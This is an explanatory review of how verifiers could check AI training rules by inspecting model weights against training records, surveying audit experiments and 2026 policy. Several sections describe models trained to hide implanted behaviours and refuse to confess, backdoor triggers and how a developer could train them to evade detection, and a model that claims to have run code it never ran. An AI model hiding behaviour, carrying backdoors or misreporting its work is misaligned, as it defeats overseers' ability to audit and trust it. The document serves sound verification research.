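# Weighing inspection of model weights against training records when verifying AI rules

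## What an AI verifier must decide and what it can examine

Verification means checking whether a party keeps the rules it has accepted. It has a long history in arms control, and since about 2023 researchers have tried to work out what it would require for artificial intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The verifier is the regulator, foreign government or international agency that does the checking. The developer, called the "Prover" in technical papers, is the company or state whose AI work is checked.

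A verifier can look at two kinds of evidence. Artifact inspection means examining the finished model and what it does when someone runs it. Process records are evidence of how the developer made the model, such as training logs, data, code and accounts of chip use. Either kind can mislead, and a developer that cheats has a strong incentive to make the two agree.

Suppose a rule limits the large-scale training of AI agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve goals, but exempts models trained only to predict. A developer has trained a large model for several months on thousands of chips and claims the exemption. The verifier must decide whether the model was trained only to predict.

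### How training produces a predictor or an agent

A modern AI model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of data in a very large collection, mostly text, and the training program corrects the weights after each error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as answers people have written to sample questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more common.

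The exempt model in the example follows the "Scientist AI" design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is. The developer trains it to explain and estimate, never to bring about an outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could speed up research and screen the actions of riskier AI agents while carrying far less danger of escaping human control. They do not propose a legal category, but a government that accepted their argument would have a reason to write this kind of exemption.

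Bengio and colleagues' definitions make the exemption hard to apply. They define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Agency comes in degrees that depend on intelligence, goal-directedness and what the paper calls affordances, the range of actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Because agency is a matter of degree, a rule about "agents" needs a threshold. A ban on reinforcement learning would not be a good substitute, because Bengio and colleagues also warn that a model can pick up human goals and deceptive habits by imitating people.

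Anyone who holds a non-agentic predictor can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and telling it what happened. The weights need not change, so a rule about training cannot cover this, and the verifier would need a separate rule about deployment. The example covers only training, where the verifier must decide whether the developer ever trained the model to pursue goals by acting.

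### The claims the verifier needs

The verifier can grant the exemption only if three claims are true: the training the developer describes produced the model, that training had the permitted properties, and the developer left no other large training run out of its declaration.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, give these claims a more exact form. They consider activity that uses thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, and they assume that developers first declare what chips they own and how they use them. Their framework has four subgoals:

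- 1.A: the developer's declared uses of computing power really happened as declared.
- 1.B: the models, data and code in those declared uses have the required properties.
- 2.A: the developer made no undeclared large-scale use of the data centres that the verifier knows about.
- 2.B: the developer has no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use for a violation.

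Baker and colleagues started from a distinction that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to states' nuclear declarations. A declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Correctness corresponds to subgoal 1.A and completeness to subgoals 2.A and 2.B. Subgoal 1.B covers the honest declaration of a forbidden act, which can be both correct and complete. A developer might truthfully report a stage of reinforcement learning and hope that the verifier overlooks it, or argue that it was too minor to make the model an agent. Better evidence would not settle that argument, because the two sides agree on the facts and disagree only about the rule.

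A developer that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one subgoal, so Baker and colleagues put the overall chance of detecting a violation at roughly the chance for the weakest subgoal. If the verifier would catch a false training history 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the overall chance is about 30%, and better checks on the training history would barely raise it. The working paper describes two limits of this approximation. A hidden data centre may cost so much that the developer takes a riskier route, and small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one.

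If a rule covers only development, as in the example, the verifier can skip some of this work. Baker and colleagues suggest that it need not check every detail of what the other chips were doing if it can establish how much computing power went into development and how much into everything else. Reinforcement learning makes that division harder to establish because the model has to run to make its attempts. Much of the work therefore resembles ordinary use of a finished model, and a developer could try to pass it off as such.

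### What the weights can answer

A verifier that has the weights can test the model's behaviour directly, which is relevant to subgoal 1.B. This is much better than testing a public product. Baker and colleagues point out that checks through a website would miss systems that the developer keeps private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the verifier's queries and give them special answers.

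Even with direct access, a verifier could examine the wrong model, because a developer could hand over a tamer one than it uses. Scher and Thiergart name "ensuring the correct model is evaluated" as one of the main difficulties. They propose a protected environment on the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and helps establish that the tested and deployed weights are the same. The value of an attestation, a statement signed by hardware about what it ran, depends on how well the chip resists tampering. The tests are also immature. Scher and Thiergart worked on their report at MIRI, whose March 2026 *Summary* of it adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

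A model's behaviour also doesn't reliably show how it was trained. If the model produces shrewd plans when a tester asks for them, the developer may have rewarded it for carrying out plans, or it may have read many plans in its pre-training data. Baker and colleagues raise the same issue about safety, since a model that is open to misuse may have lost its safeguards through fine-tuning or had poor ones from the start. Researchers have recovered some facts about training from weights alone, with uneven success, but the data, the scoring code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) provide more direct evidence. Together with the settings, these make up the training transcript.

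The limit is much stricter on the question of completeness, because weights alone cannot show that no second model exists. Suppose the developer copies the finished predictor and trains the copy as an agent on other chips. The original file does not change, so even a flawless examination of it would describe the predictor correctly and miss the agent. If the predictor had learned from the agent's outputs, its weights might conceivably carry a trace, but finding no trace would not rule out a hidden agent.

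| Subgoal | Claim in the example | What the weights can contribute | What records and inspections can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared training produced this model | A match with the transcript's final checkpoint, and some clues to origin | A re-run of selected training steps to see whether they give the declared result |
| 1.B | No stage trained the model to pursue goals by acting | Behaviour under test | The data, scoring code and settings of each stage |
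| 2.A | Known data centres did no other large training | Nothing that could rule it out | An account of chip time, with any unexplained remainder |
| 2.B | No hidden data centre exists | Nothing that could rule it out | Chip tracking, site visits, informants and intelligence |

### What records can answer, and where they stop

The last column of the table describes what such evidence could do in principle, but the tools are much less advanced than that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, classifies cryptographic proofs that a particular training process produced a particular model as "requires R&D". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about methods for proving which data a model was trained on.

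A training transcript covers only the run it describes, and a data centre's log covers only that data centre, even if both are accurate and complete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how a cheater might exploit this by doing the forbidden research on a secret cluster and then bringing the results to a large monitored cluster for the compute-intensive training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that would produce evidence of how a cluster used its chips, which a verifier could use for subgoals 1.A and 1.B, but the paper places undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope".

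Checking completeness therefore requires counting chips and the hours they run. Scher and Thiergart write that a data centre's operator would have to argue that, after the verifier has checked its declared activities, too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips because large AI clusters are specialised and physically conspicuous, while data and algorithms take up little space. They describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, that could support such a count. Someone still has to establish that the list of data centres is complete, which cannot be done from logs alone.

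Confidentiality limits the verifier's access to both weights and training records. Weights, code and training data are a developer's most valuable secrets, and a rival state would gain by stealing them. Baker and colleagues therefore want automated tests that examine the full declaration but reveal very little, at the minimum a yes or no on compliance. A verifier under those terms sees only the test result, not the evidence itself, so it has to know how far to trust the test.

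### How much a result should count

A test's hit rate is the share of violators it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant parties it flags. Neither rate is very informative without the other. The likelihood ratio combines them by dividing the probability of a finding if the developer broke the rule by the probability of the same finding if the developer kept it.

Suppose a test flags 60% of violators and 20% of compliant parties. If it flags a developer, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. If it does not, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, because the test misses 40% of violators and clears 80% of compliant parties. The verifier multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. If it began with odds of 1 to 4 that the developer had cheated, a probability of 20%, a flag raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%, so the developer is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. A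 clean result lowers the odds only to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

Published figures can look far better than this and still need careful reading. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a graphics processor's electric current for a total of 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detector that had learned only from permitted work (idling and running a model) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in any of five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

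One alarm is too few to estimate a rate confidently, but if that rate held, a monitor would raise about 245 false alarms over a 90-day training period, and virtually every honest developer would trigger at least one. An alarm alone would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the verifier would have to look at how often alarms occurred and how long they lasted. The experiment also treats all training as forbidden. In the example, the exempt model requires months of training, so the verifier could not use a current sensor that recognises training to determine whether the training under way was exempt.

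More troublingly, Kimpson reports that an operator can corrupt the detector by running training during the reference recording from which it learns what honest work looks like. The detector can then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work, so the verifier can't tell from the false-alarm rate that the hit rate has collapsed. Any hit rate applies only to the conditions of the trial that produced it, and in verification the developer often controls some of those conditions.

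### Duties and proposals in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no known binding international agreement requires developers to give an outside verifier both a model's weights and its training records. However, some domestic regulators can legally demand documents or access, notably under the European Union's AI Act.

The nearest thing in the United States is a pledge by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the passages it quotes do not specify what the auditor may examine. In November several governments and AI companies endorsed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", under which the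 companies will permit some independent testing of their models, a step towards artifact inspection. The call is non-binding, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* notes, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta among those that have not signed.

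Washington and Beijing have gone no further than talks. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that they had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries could set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive AI governance. In November the US Treasury Secretary announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks, so a verifier has no text to check conduct against.

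Research proposals are more ambitious. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier cooperation between the two countries to explore what joint verification could and could not do. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, but thought that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments gave them the authority to enter. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 nuclear safeguards tools with possible AI counterparts and rated mandatory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because they would require a central body with the power to compel developers to report.

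## Experiments on reading a model's training from its weights

A verifier with a model's weights can ask the model test questions, record its internal activity, analyse the weights as numbers, or train it a little further and see how it changes. Researchers tried all of these in 2025 and 2026. In most experiments they trained the models themselves, so they knew the right answer and could check whether a method recovered it.

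### Searching for implanted behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights. Some behaviours are mild, such as constant flattery. Others would worry a regulator more, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, some by supervised fine-tuning on evasive answers and others with a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

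An AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied passages, which the questioned model continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. It is a black-box tool because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

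White-box tools use activations, the numbers a network passes from layer to layer as it processes an input. None of them matched the best black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. The altered models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. With current tools, a verifier that negotiated for access to a model's internals might therefore learn less from them than from good prompting.

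Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In a real inspection, the developer would choose the training method, and the verifier might not know which one the developer had used.

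AuditBench also leaves open how a model acquired its behaviour, which the exemption for predictors depends on. The agent had to name a behaviour, which it could do without knowing whether the model had learned it from conversations or documents.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested models by training them further. They reasoned that a model which already shows a behaviour in rare circumstances will learn to show it everywhere more quickly than a model without it. They trained a random share of the adjustable weights, usually 3% to 25%, on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, and compared the result with a control. Training too few weights taught neither model anything, while training too many taught both the behaviour and removed the difference between them.

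In the simplest test, Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models with 8 billion weights. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models within each pair, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models with 14 billion weights from the original model, although they had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

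Their most relevant result concerns a behaviour that nobody implanted on purpose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of this behaviour produced 64% of the effect of training all the adjustable weights. The equivalent figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model.

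A verifier could try the same thing on a supposed predictor, using examples of goal-directed action. It would need a control model of similar size and pre-training that was known never to have had agentic training, and there may be no such control for a very large model. Kane and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Recovering what the training data contained

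Other researchers have tried to infer the training data itself. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 fine-tuned models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion weights, to the original models. They fed both versions 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each sample. They averaged the difference between the two versions' activations and translated it into related words. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

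An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its general training as a chat assistant.

However, every example in these narrow fine-tunes shared a theme. Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting, meaning that the network learned to carry the theme into everything it processed. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying little more than the topic. The mixing sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well. Broad training as a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces. A developer training a general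 agent would use many kinds of task anyway, and so might remove most of the trace without trying to hide anything.

The proportions of different data are another target. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate them from the model before fine-tuning and the model afterwards. The method first draws a line between the two sets of weights and picks 15 points on it. Each point is a stand-in for a missing checkpoint:

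θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ(before) + α × θ(after), with α between 0 and 1.

At each point, the method samples every candidate kind of data and measures how strongly training on it would push the weights towards the finished model. Data that made up a large share of the fine-tuning should push harder. A small network, trained on fine-tunes with known mixtures, uses these measurements to estimate each kind's share.

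Huang and colleagues tested whether the share of each kind of data in a model's training can be estimated from its weights. They used BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, and 40 mixtures from each of four text collections. The estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, while assuming equal shares would have been off by 15.4. The kinds of data were classes within one collection, such as news topics, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the method would distinguish recordings of agents at work from other text. The estimated shares always add up to 100% across the kinds of data that the verifier supplies, so if the developer used another kind, the method would divide its share among those.

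Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, compared what a verifier could learn from different levels of access. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Rane made 36 LoRA fine-tunes of a model with 0.8 billion weights, using 18 datasets in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify the domain of a dataset it had not been trained on. The classifier was right 64% of the time using the model's outputs, 61% using activations and 42% using statistics on the weights, compared with 20% for guessing.

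The figure for weights is the least certain. Its 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the similarity between fine-tunes on the same dataset, runs from 19% to 64%, which includes chance. When Rane increased the size of the add-on, the weight-based classifier labelled all five of the largest add-ons medical, but only one was. The weights may contain more information about training than these results show, since Rane summarised them with fairly crude measures of size and shape. Still, the ordering agrees with AuditBench, where the investigator also learned more from outputs than from internals.

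### Analysing weights without running the model

Static analysis has done better on a more specific target, the backdoor, which is a trigger phrase that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. For *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly but, after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested.

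Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the change made by fine-tuning, ΔW. For each token k, it takes the numbers x(k) that the original model feeds into a layer when it reads that token, and computes the size of ΔW × x(k). This measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. The raw scores are of little use, because all fine-tunes of one model tend to change its response to the same tokens. The method therefore compares each score with the scores from several fine-tunes known to be clean:

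z(k) = (score of k − average clean score of k) / standard deviation of the clean scores of k.

The method picks the token with the highest z from a vocabulary of about 50,000. That token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and Khilar never had to run the suspect model to find it.

As a yes-or-no detector, the method flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects and none of six clean models. An earlier version wrongly flagged two of those six. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. This harmless difference looked like a backdoor until Khilar rescaled the measurements.

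Khilar designed this statistic for one kind of trace. A general-purpose AI model that could read any weights would be much more useful to a verifier, and Takehi and colleagues had reported that GPT-6 Astra could do some of this. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights. Ahmed gave Claude the weights as text, with no tools and no way to run the networks.

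For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animal and vehicle pictures, Claude named the dataset with at least 90% confidence and pointed to a real pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. But it still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, after Ahmed scrambled the weights. It also guessed CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different output positions, Claude found the grouping again but named the classes in their usual order, and misidentified every pair it interpreted.

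These results come mostly from single runs on tiny networks, and Ahmed did not test GPT-6 Astra. They do suggest that before trusting any such reading, a verifier should scramble the weights and check whether the answer changes. Otherwise, a language model given information about what a declared predictor is supposed to be might just repeat the declaration. According to Ahmed, even Takehi and colleagues' more favourable report found that GPT-6 Astra could not identify from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

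### Traces of reinforcement learning

For the exemption in the example, the most useful trace would be one left by reinforcement learning itself. One candidate is the share of weights that are identical before and after a training stage, which seems to be far higher for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, against 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives wider ranges, 36% to 92% against 0.6% to 18.8%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists a supervised model at 21.84%. A 30% cut-off would classify all these models correctly, but no published study appears to have tested such a cut-off on new models and reported its error rates.

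One reason for caution is that *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces the pattern mainly to rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a number format that cannot store a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.5 unless an update moves it by roughly 0.002. Developers use low learning rates because reinforcement learning becomes unstable if its steps are too large, and rounding hides many of the resulting small updates.

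The count of unchanged weights therefore detects small updates, so supervised fine-tuning at an equally low learning rate might look like reinforcement learning. A high-precision copy of the weights, in which the small updates accumulate, might not show the pattern. *Sparsity Curse* also finds that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues, which could make a long run harder to recognise than a short one. The effect may be modest, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, still had 86.0% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

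A developer might also hide the pattern by ending with a supervised stage. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) hypothesizes that supervised updates are much larger and overwrite what the model learned through reinforcement learning. If that is right, a verifier comparing only the first and last checkpoints would see mostly the effects of the supervised stage. The developer might, however, lose some of the ability it had trained for. Even a perfect test for reinforcement learning would not be a test for agency because, as Bengio and colleagues warned, a model can also acquire goals by imitating people.

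### The need for an authentic earlier checkpoint

Minder's activation differences, WARP, Khilar's backdoor statistic and the counts of unchanged weights all compare a model with an earlier version of itself. The experimenters could easily get that version because they usually started from a public model and fine-tuned it themselves. In the example, the developer trained its model from scratch and alone holds the earlier checkpoints. It also has a motive to supply a misleading one.

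Suppose a developer pre-trained a network, trained it for two months as an agent, and finished with a week of harmless fine-tuning on questions and answers. The developer could give the verifier the checkpoint from the end of the agent training and call it the pre-trained model. Any comparison of that checkpoint with the final model would accurately show only the week of harmless fine-tuning. To discover the deception, the verifier would need an even earlier checkpoint to establish how the supposed pre-trained model was made. The verifier could keep checking earlier checkpoints in the same way until it reached the random numbers with which training began.

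These weight tests rely on an earlier checkpoint, which is itself a process record, so they are no more trustworthy than the evidence that the checkpoint is authentic. The verifier would have to authenticate the checkpoint separately, for instance by checking the training log against the saved checkpoints. Black-box questioning avoids this problem, as does limited-parameter fine-tuning if the verifier can find a suitable control elsewhere.

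### Frontier models and developers who expect the test

None of these experiments examined a closed frontier model. Apart from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which only the unchanged weights were counted, the largest models examined were AuditBench's, with 70 billion weights. Khilar's models all had half a billion weights or fewer, and there is some evidence that such methods work less well on larger models. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing.

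Tests against a developer who knows what to expect are almost as scarce. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, but did not train them against each auditing tool. Khilar ran such a test by adding the detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty, so that training reduced the trace while installing the backdoor. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change. The detection method had identified the trigger in both designs used for this test before the penalty was added, but identified it in neither afterward, at any of four penalty strengths.

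Khilar also defeated it by keeping the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filling them with random noise of a plausible size. The penalised backdoors still left a trace, since the trigger ranked first in at least one layer of every model. A verifier could report the top candidate from each layer instead of one overall, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

A real developer would probably know the statistic in advance. Scher and Thiergart's protected environment, for example, runs only code that both sides have approved, so the developer would see the test before handing over the model and could train the model to evade it. Keeping the test secret would preserve its hit rate but make it harder for the developer to trust that the test does not extract the developer's secrets.

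According to Khilar, Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient examination of the weights will detect, so even with better tests, inspectors cannot be sure of finding it.

### Implanted behaviours as a stand-in for agency

These experiments are also weaker evidence about AI agents because researchers gave most of the models one specific habit through a short fine-tune. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones in which a worrying behaviour emerges more diffusely.

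Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately implanted. They gave an AI agent three white-box tools that had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, and asked it to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. On two open models, with 8 and 27 billion weights, none of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This weakens the case for assuming that success on implanted habits will carry over to natural ones. It doesn't show that the tools would fail in an audit, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues' results on natural behaviours are more encouraging, but they concern one specific habit, inventing the results of code.

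Agency is much broader and may not be hidden. A model trained generally as an agent would probably show agency across many tasks, and a tester could see capable planning without any special tool, but the origin of that planning would remain in dispute. A more relevant experiment would train many pairs of models from one large pre-trained checkpoint, with one model in each pair trained to achieve outcomes and the other to estimate how likely the same outcomes are. Researchers could then measure how often a weight test distinguishes the two, including when the trainer knows the test. None of the experiments described here does this.

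### Likelihood ratios from the published rates

Few published results include both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Where the ratio of the two can be calculated, it applies to the hypothesis tested in the experiment, such as the presence of a backdoor, so the verifier cannot use it directly as a ratio for agentic training.

| Test | Hits | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
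| AuditBench agent with its best tool | 58.0% of runs | None in the main results | Cannot be computed |
| Activation differences | Broad aim named for 91% of models | None in the main results | Cannot be computed |
| Khilar's backdoor detector | Every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects | 0 of 6 clean models | At least about 2.5 |
| Rane's domain classifier | 42% from weights, 61% from activations, 64% from outputs | Only partly described | Roughly 3, 6 and 7 |
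| WARP | Average error in estimated shares | Does not apply | Cannot be computed |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Models separated from controls | No rate | Cannot be computed |
| Share of unchanged weights | Ranges that do not overlap | No rate | Cannot be computed |

Khilar's detector raised no false alarms, which formally gives an infinite ratio, but six clean models are far too few to support that. If the true false-alarm rate were 39%, six clean models in a row would still pass about 5% of the time, so the data support a ratio of only about 1 / 0.39, or 2.5, with 95% confidence. At that ratio, a verifier who initially put the chance of a backdoor at 20% could raise it to about 38% after an alarm. The earlier version of the detector, with two false alarms in six, would give a ratio of 3. Both ratios assume that the developer has not trained against the statistic, as was the case throughout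 the 50-suspect run.

The approximate ratios for Rane's classifier are calculated as if its mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong domains. For the classifier using weights, this gives 0.42 / 0.15, or nearly 3. But the mistakes were not spread evenly. Using activations, the classifier labelled four of eight medical models as creative writing, and it labelled at most five of the eight creative models correctly. A "creative" label therefore favours creative writing over medicine by a ratio of at most 0.625 / 0.5 = 1.25, which is almost no help in deciding between those two domains.

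A more basic problem with AuditBench is that its agent always finishes with ten guesses. It would produce ten for an honest model too, so the verifier would need a way to confirm or reject them. Even if that method were perfect and false alarms never occurred, finding nothing with the best tool would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42, which would lower a 20% suspicion to about 10%. For the models that were hardest to audit, where average success was 22.2%, the ratio would be 0.78 and the suspicion would fall only to 16%. Any false alarms would bring these ratios closer to 1.

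The counts of unchanged weights are the most relevant to the exemption, but they don't yield a ratio either. The published ranges for the two kinds of training don't overlap, but they come from models that researchers picked for comparison, none of which came from a developer trying to make one kind look like the other.

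## Experiments on checking training logs against saved checkpoints

A verifier can authenticate a checkpoint by repeating the training that supposedly produced it. It loads the previous checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the training transcript. If every checkpoint passes, all the way back to the random initial weights, the transcript accounts for the finished model.

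In 2021, computer scientists proposed checking training logs against saved checkpoints so that people could show they had trained a model and so had a claim to own it. They called this "proof of learning". Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea for regulators as "proof of training data". Proof of learning only has to resist forgeries that cost less than honest training, because someone falsely claiming another person's model gains little from a more expensive one. A developer hiding a forbidden run might pay much more, so proof of training data has to resist expensive forgeries too. Forged transcripts had already defeated earlier schemes, and Choi and colleagues present their own tests as a first proposal, without proving them secure.

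### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Choi and colleagues set two conditions. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through valid training. Without uniqueness, a transcript could pass every re-run and still describe training that never happened. A developer free to choose the starting weights and the order of the data could search for a false transcript that ends in the same weights.

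Their protocol removes that freedom. It uses a hash, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the file changes. The developer hashes each item of data, d₁ to dₙ, and then hashes the results together with a random number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. The developer can still repeat an experiment with different seeds, because it chooses r. But if it later replaces one document in the declared dataset, the seed and the data order change, and the saved checkpoints no longer match them. The developer therefore has to finalize the dataset before training starts.

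This defence does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data as it trains and nobody can hash that data in advance. An honest developer of the exempt predictor could still use the defence, since the predictor learns from a fixed collection. A developer that declared a reinforcement learning stage could not use this protocol to prove what happened in that stage.

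### Comparing a re-run with the saved checkpoint

A re-run never reproduces a checkpoint perfectly, because chips introduce small differences in rounding. Choi and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the two results are relative to how far the weights moved. If Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, Wᵢ the declared checkpoint at its end and Ŵᵢ the result of the re-run, then:

error = distance(Ŵᵢ, Wᵢ) / average of distance(Ŵᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁) and distance(Wᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁)

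If both versions moved 10 units from the start and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.2/10, or 0.02. The same gap would be much more suspicious in a segment that moved only 0.3 units. The verifier has to choose a tolerance, and lowering it catches more false segments but also rejects more honest ones.

Choi and colleagues point out that a government that re-ran all training to audit it would need as much computing power as all the developers together used for training. They therefore re-run only a few segments and check every segment with tests that need less computing power.

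### Using memorisation to test the data

The cheaper tests rely on a habit of language models, which temporarily overfit to whatever they have just read. Loss is a measure of a model's prediction error. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on validation data − loss on d

Validation data is text that the developer held back from training. If the average loss on it is 3.2 and the loss on document d is 3.0, the memorisation score is 0.2. In the experiments, the average score for a segment's documents peaked at the checkpoint saved just after the model had trained on them, then fell as training continued. The pattern was even clearer in the jump in score from one checkpoint to the next.

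A verifier can use these jumps to check the data order. Suppose it picks 100 documents that the transcript assigns to one segment and counts how many had a larger jump than the median for the whole dataset. If the order is false, the count should be about 50. If the count is 70, the order is very probably genuine, since a false order would give a count that high only about once in 25,000 tries.

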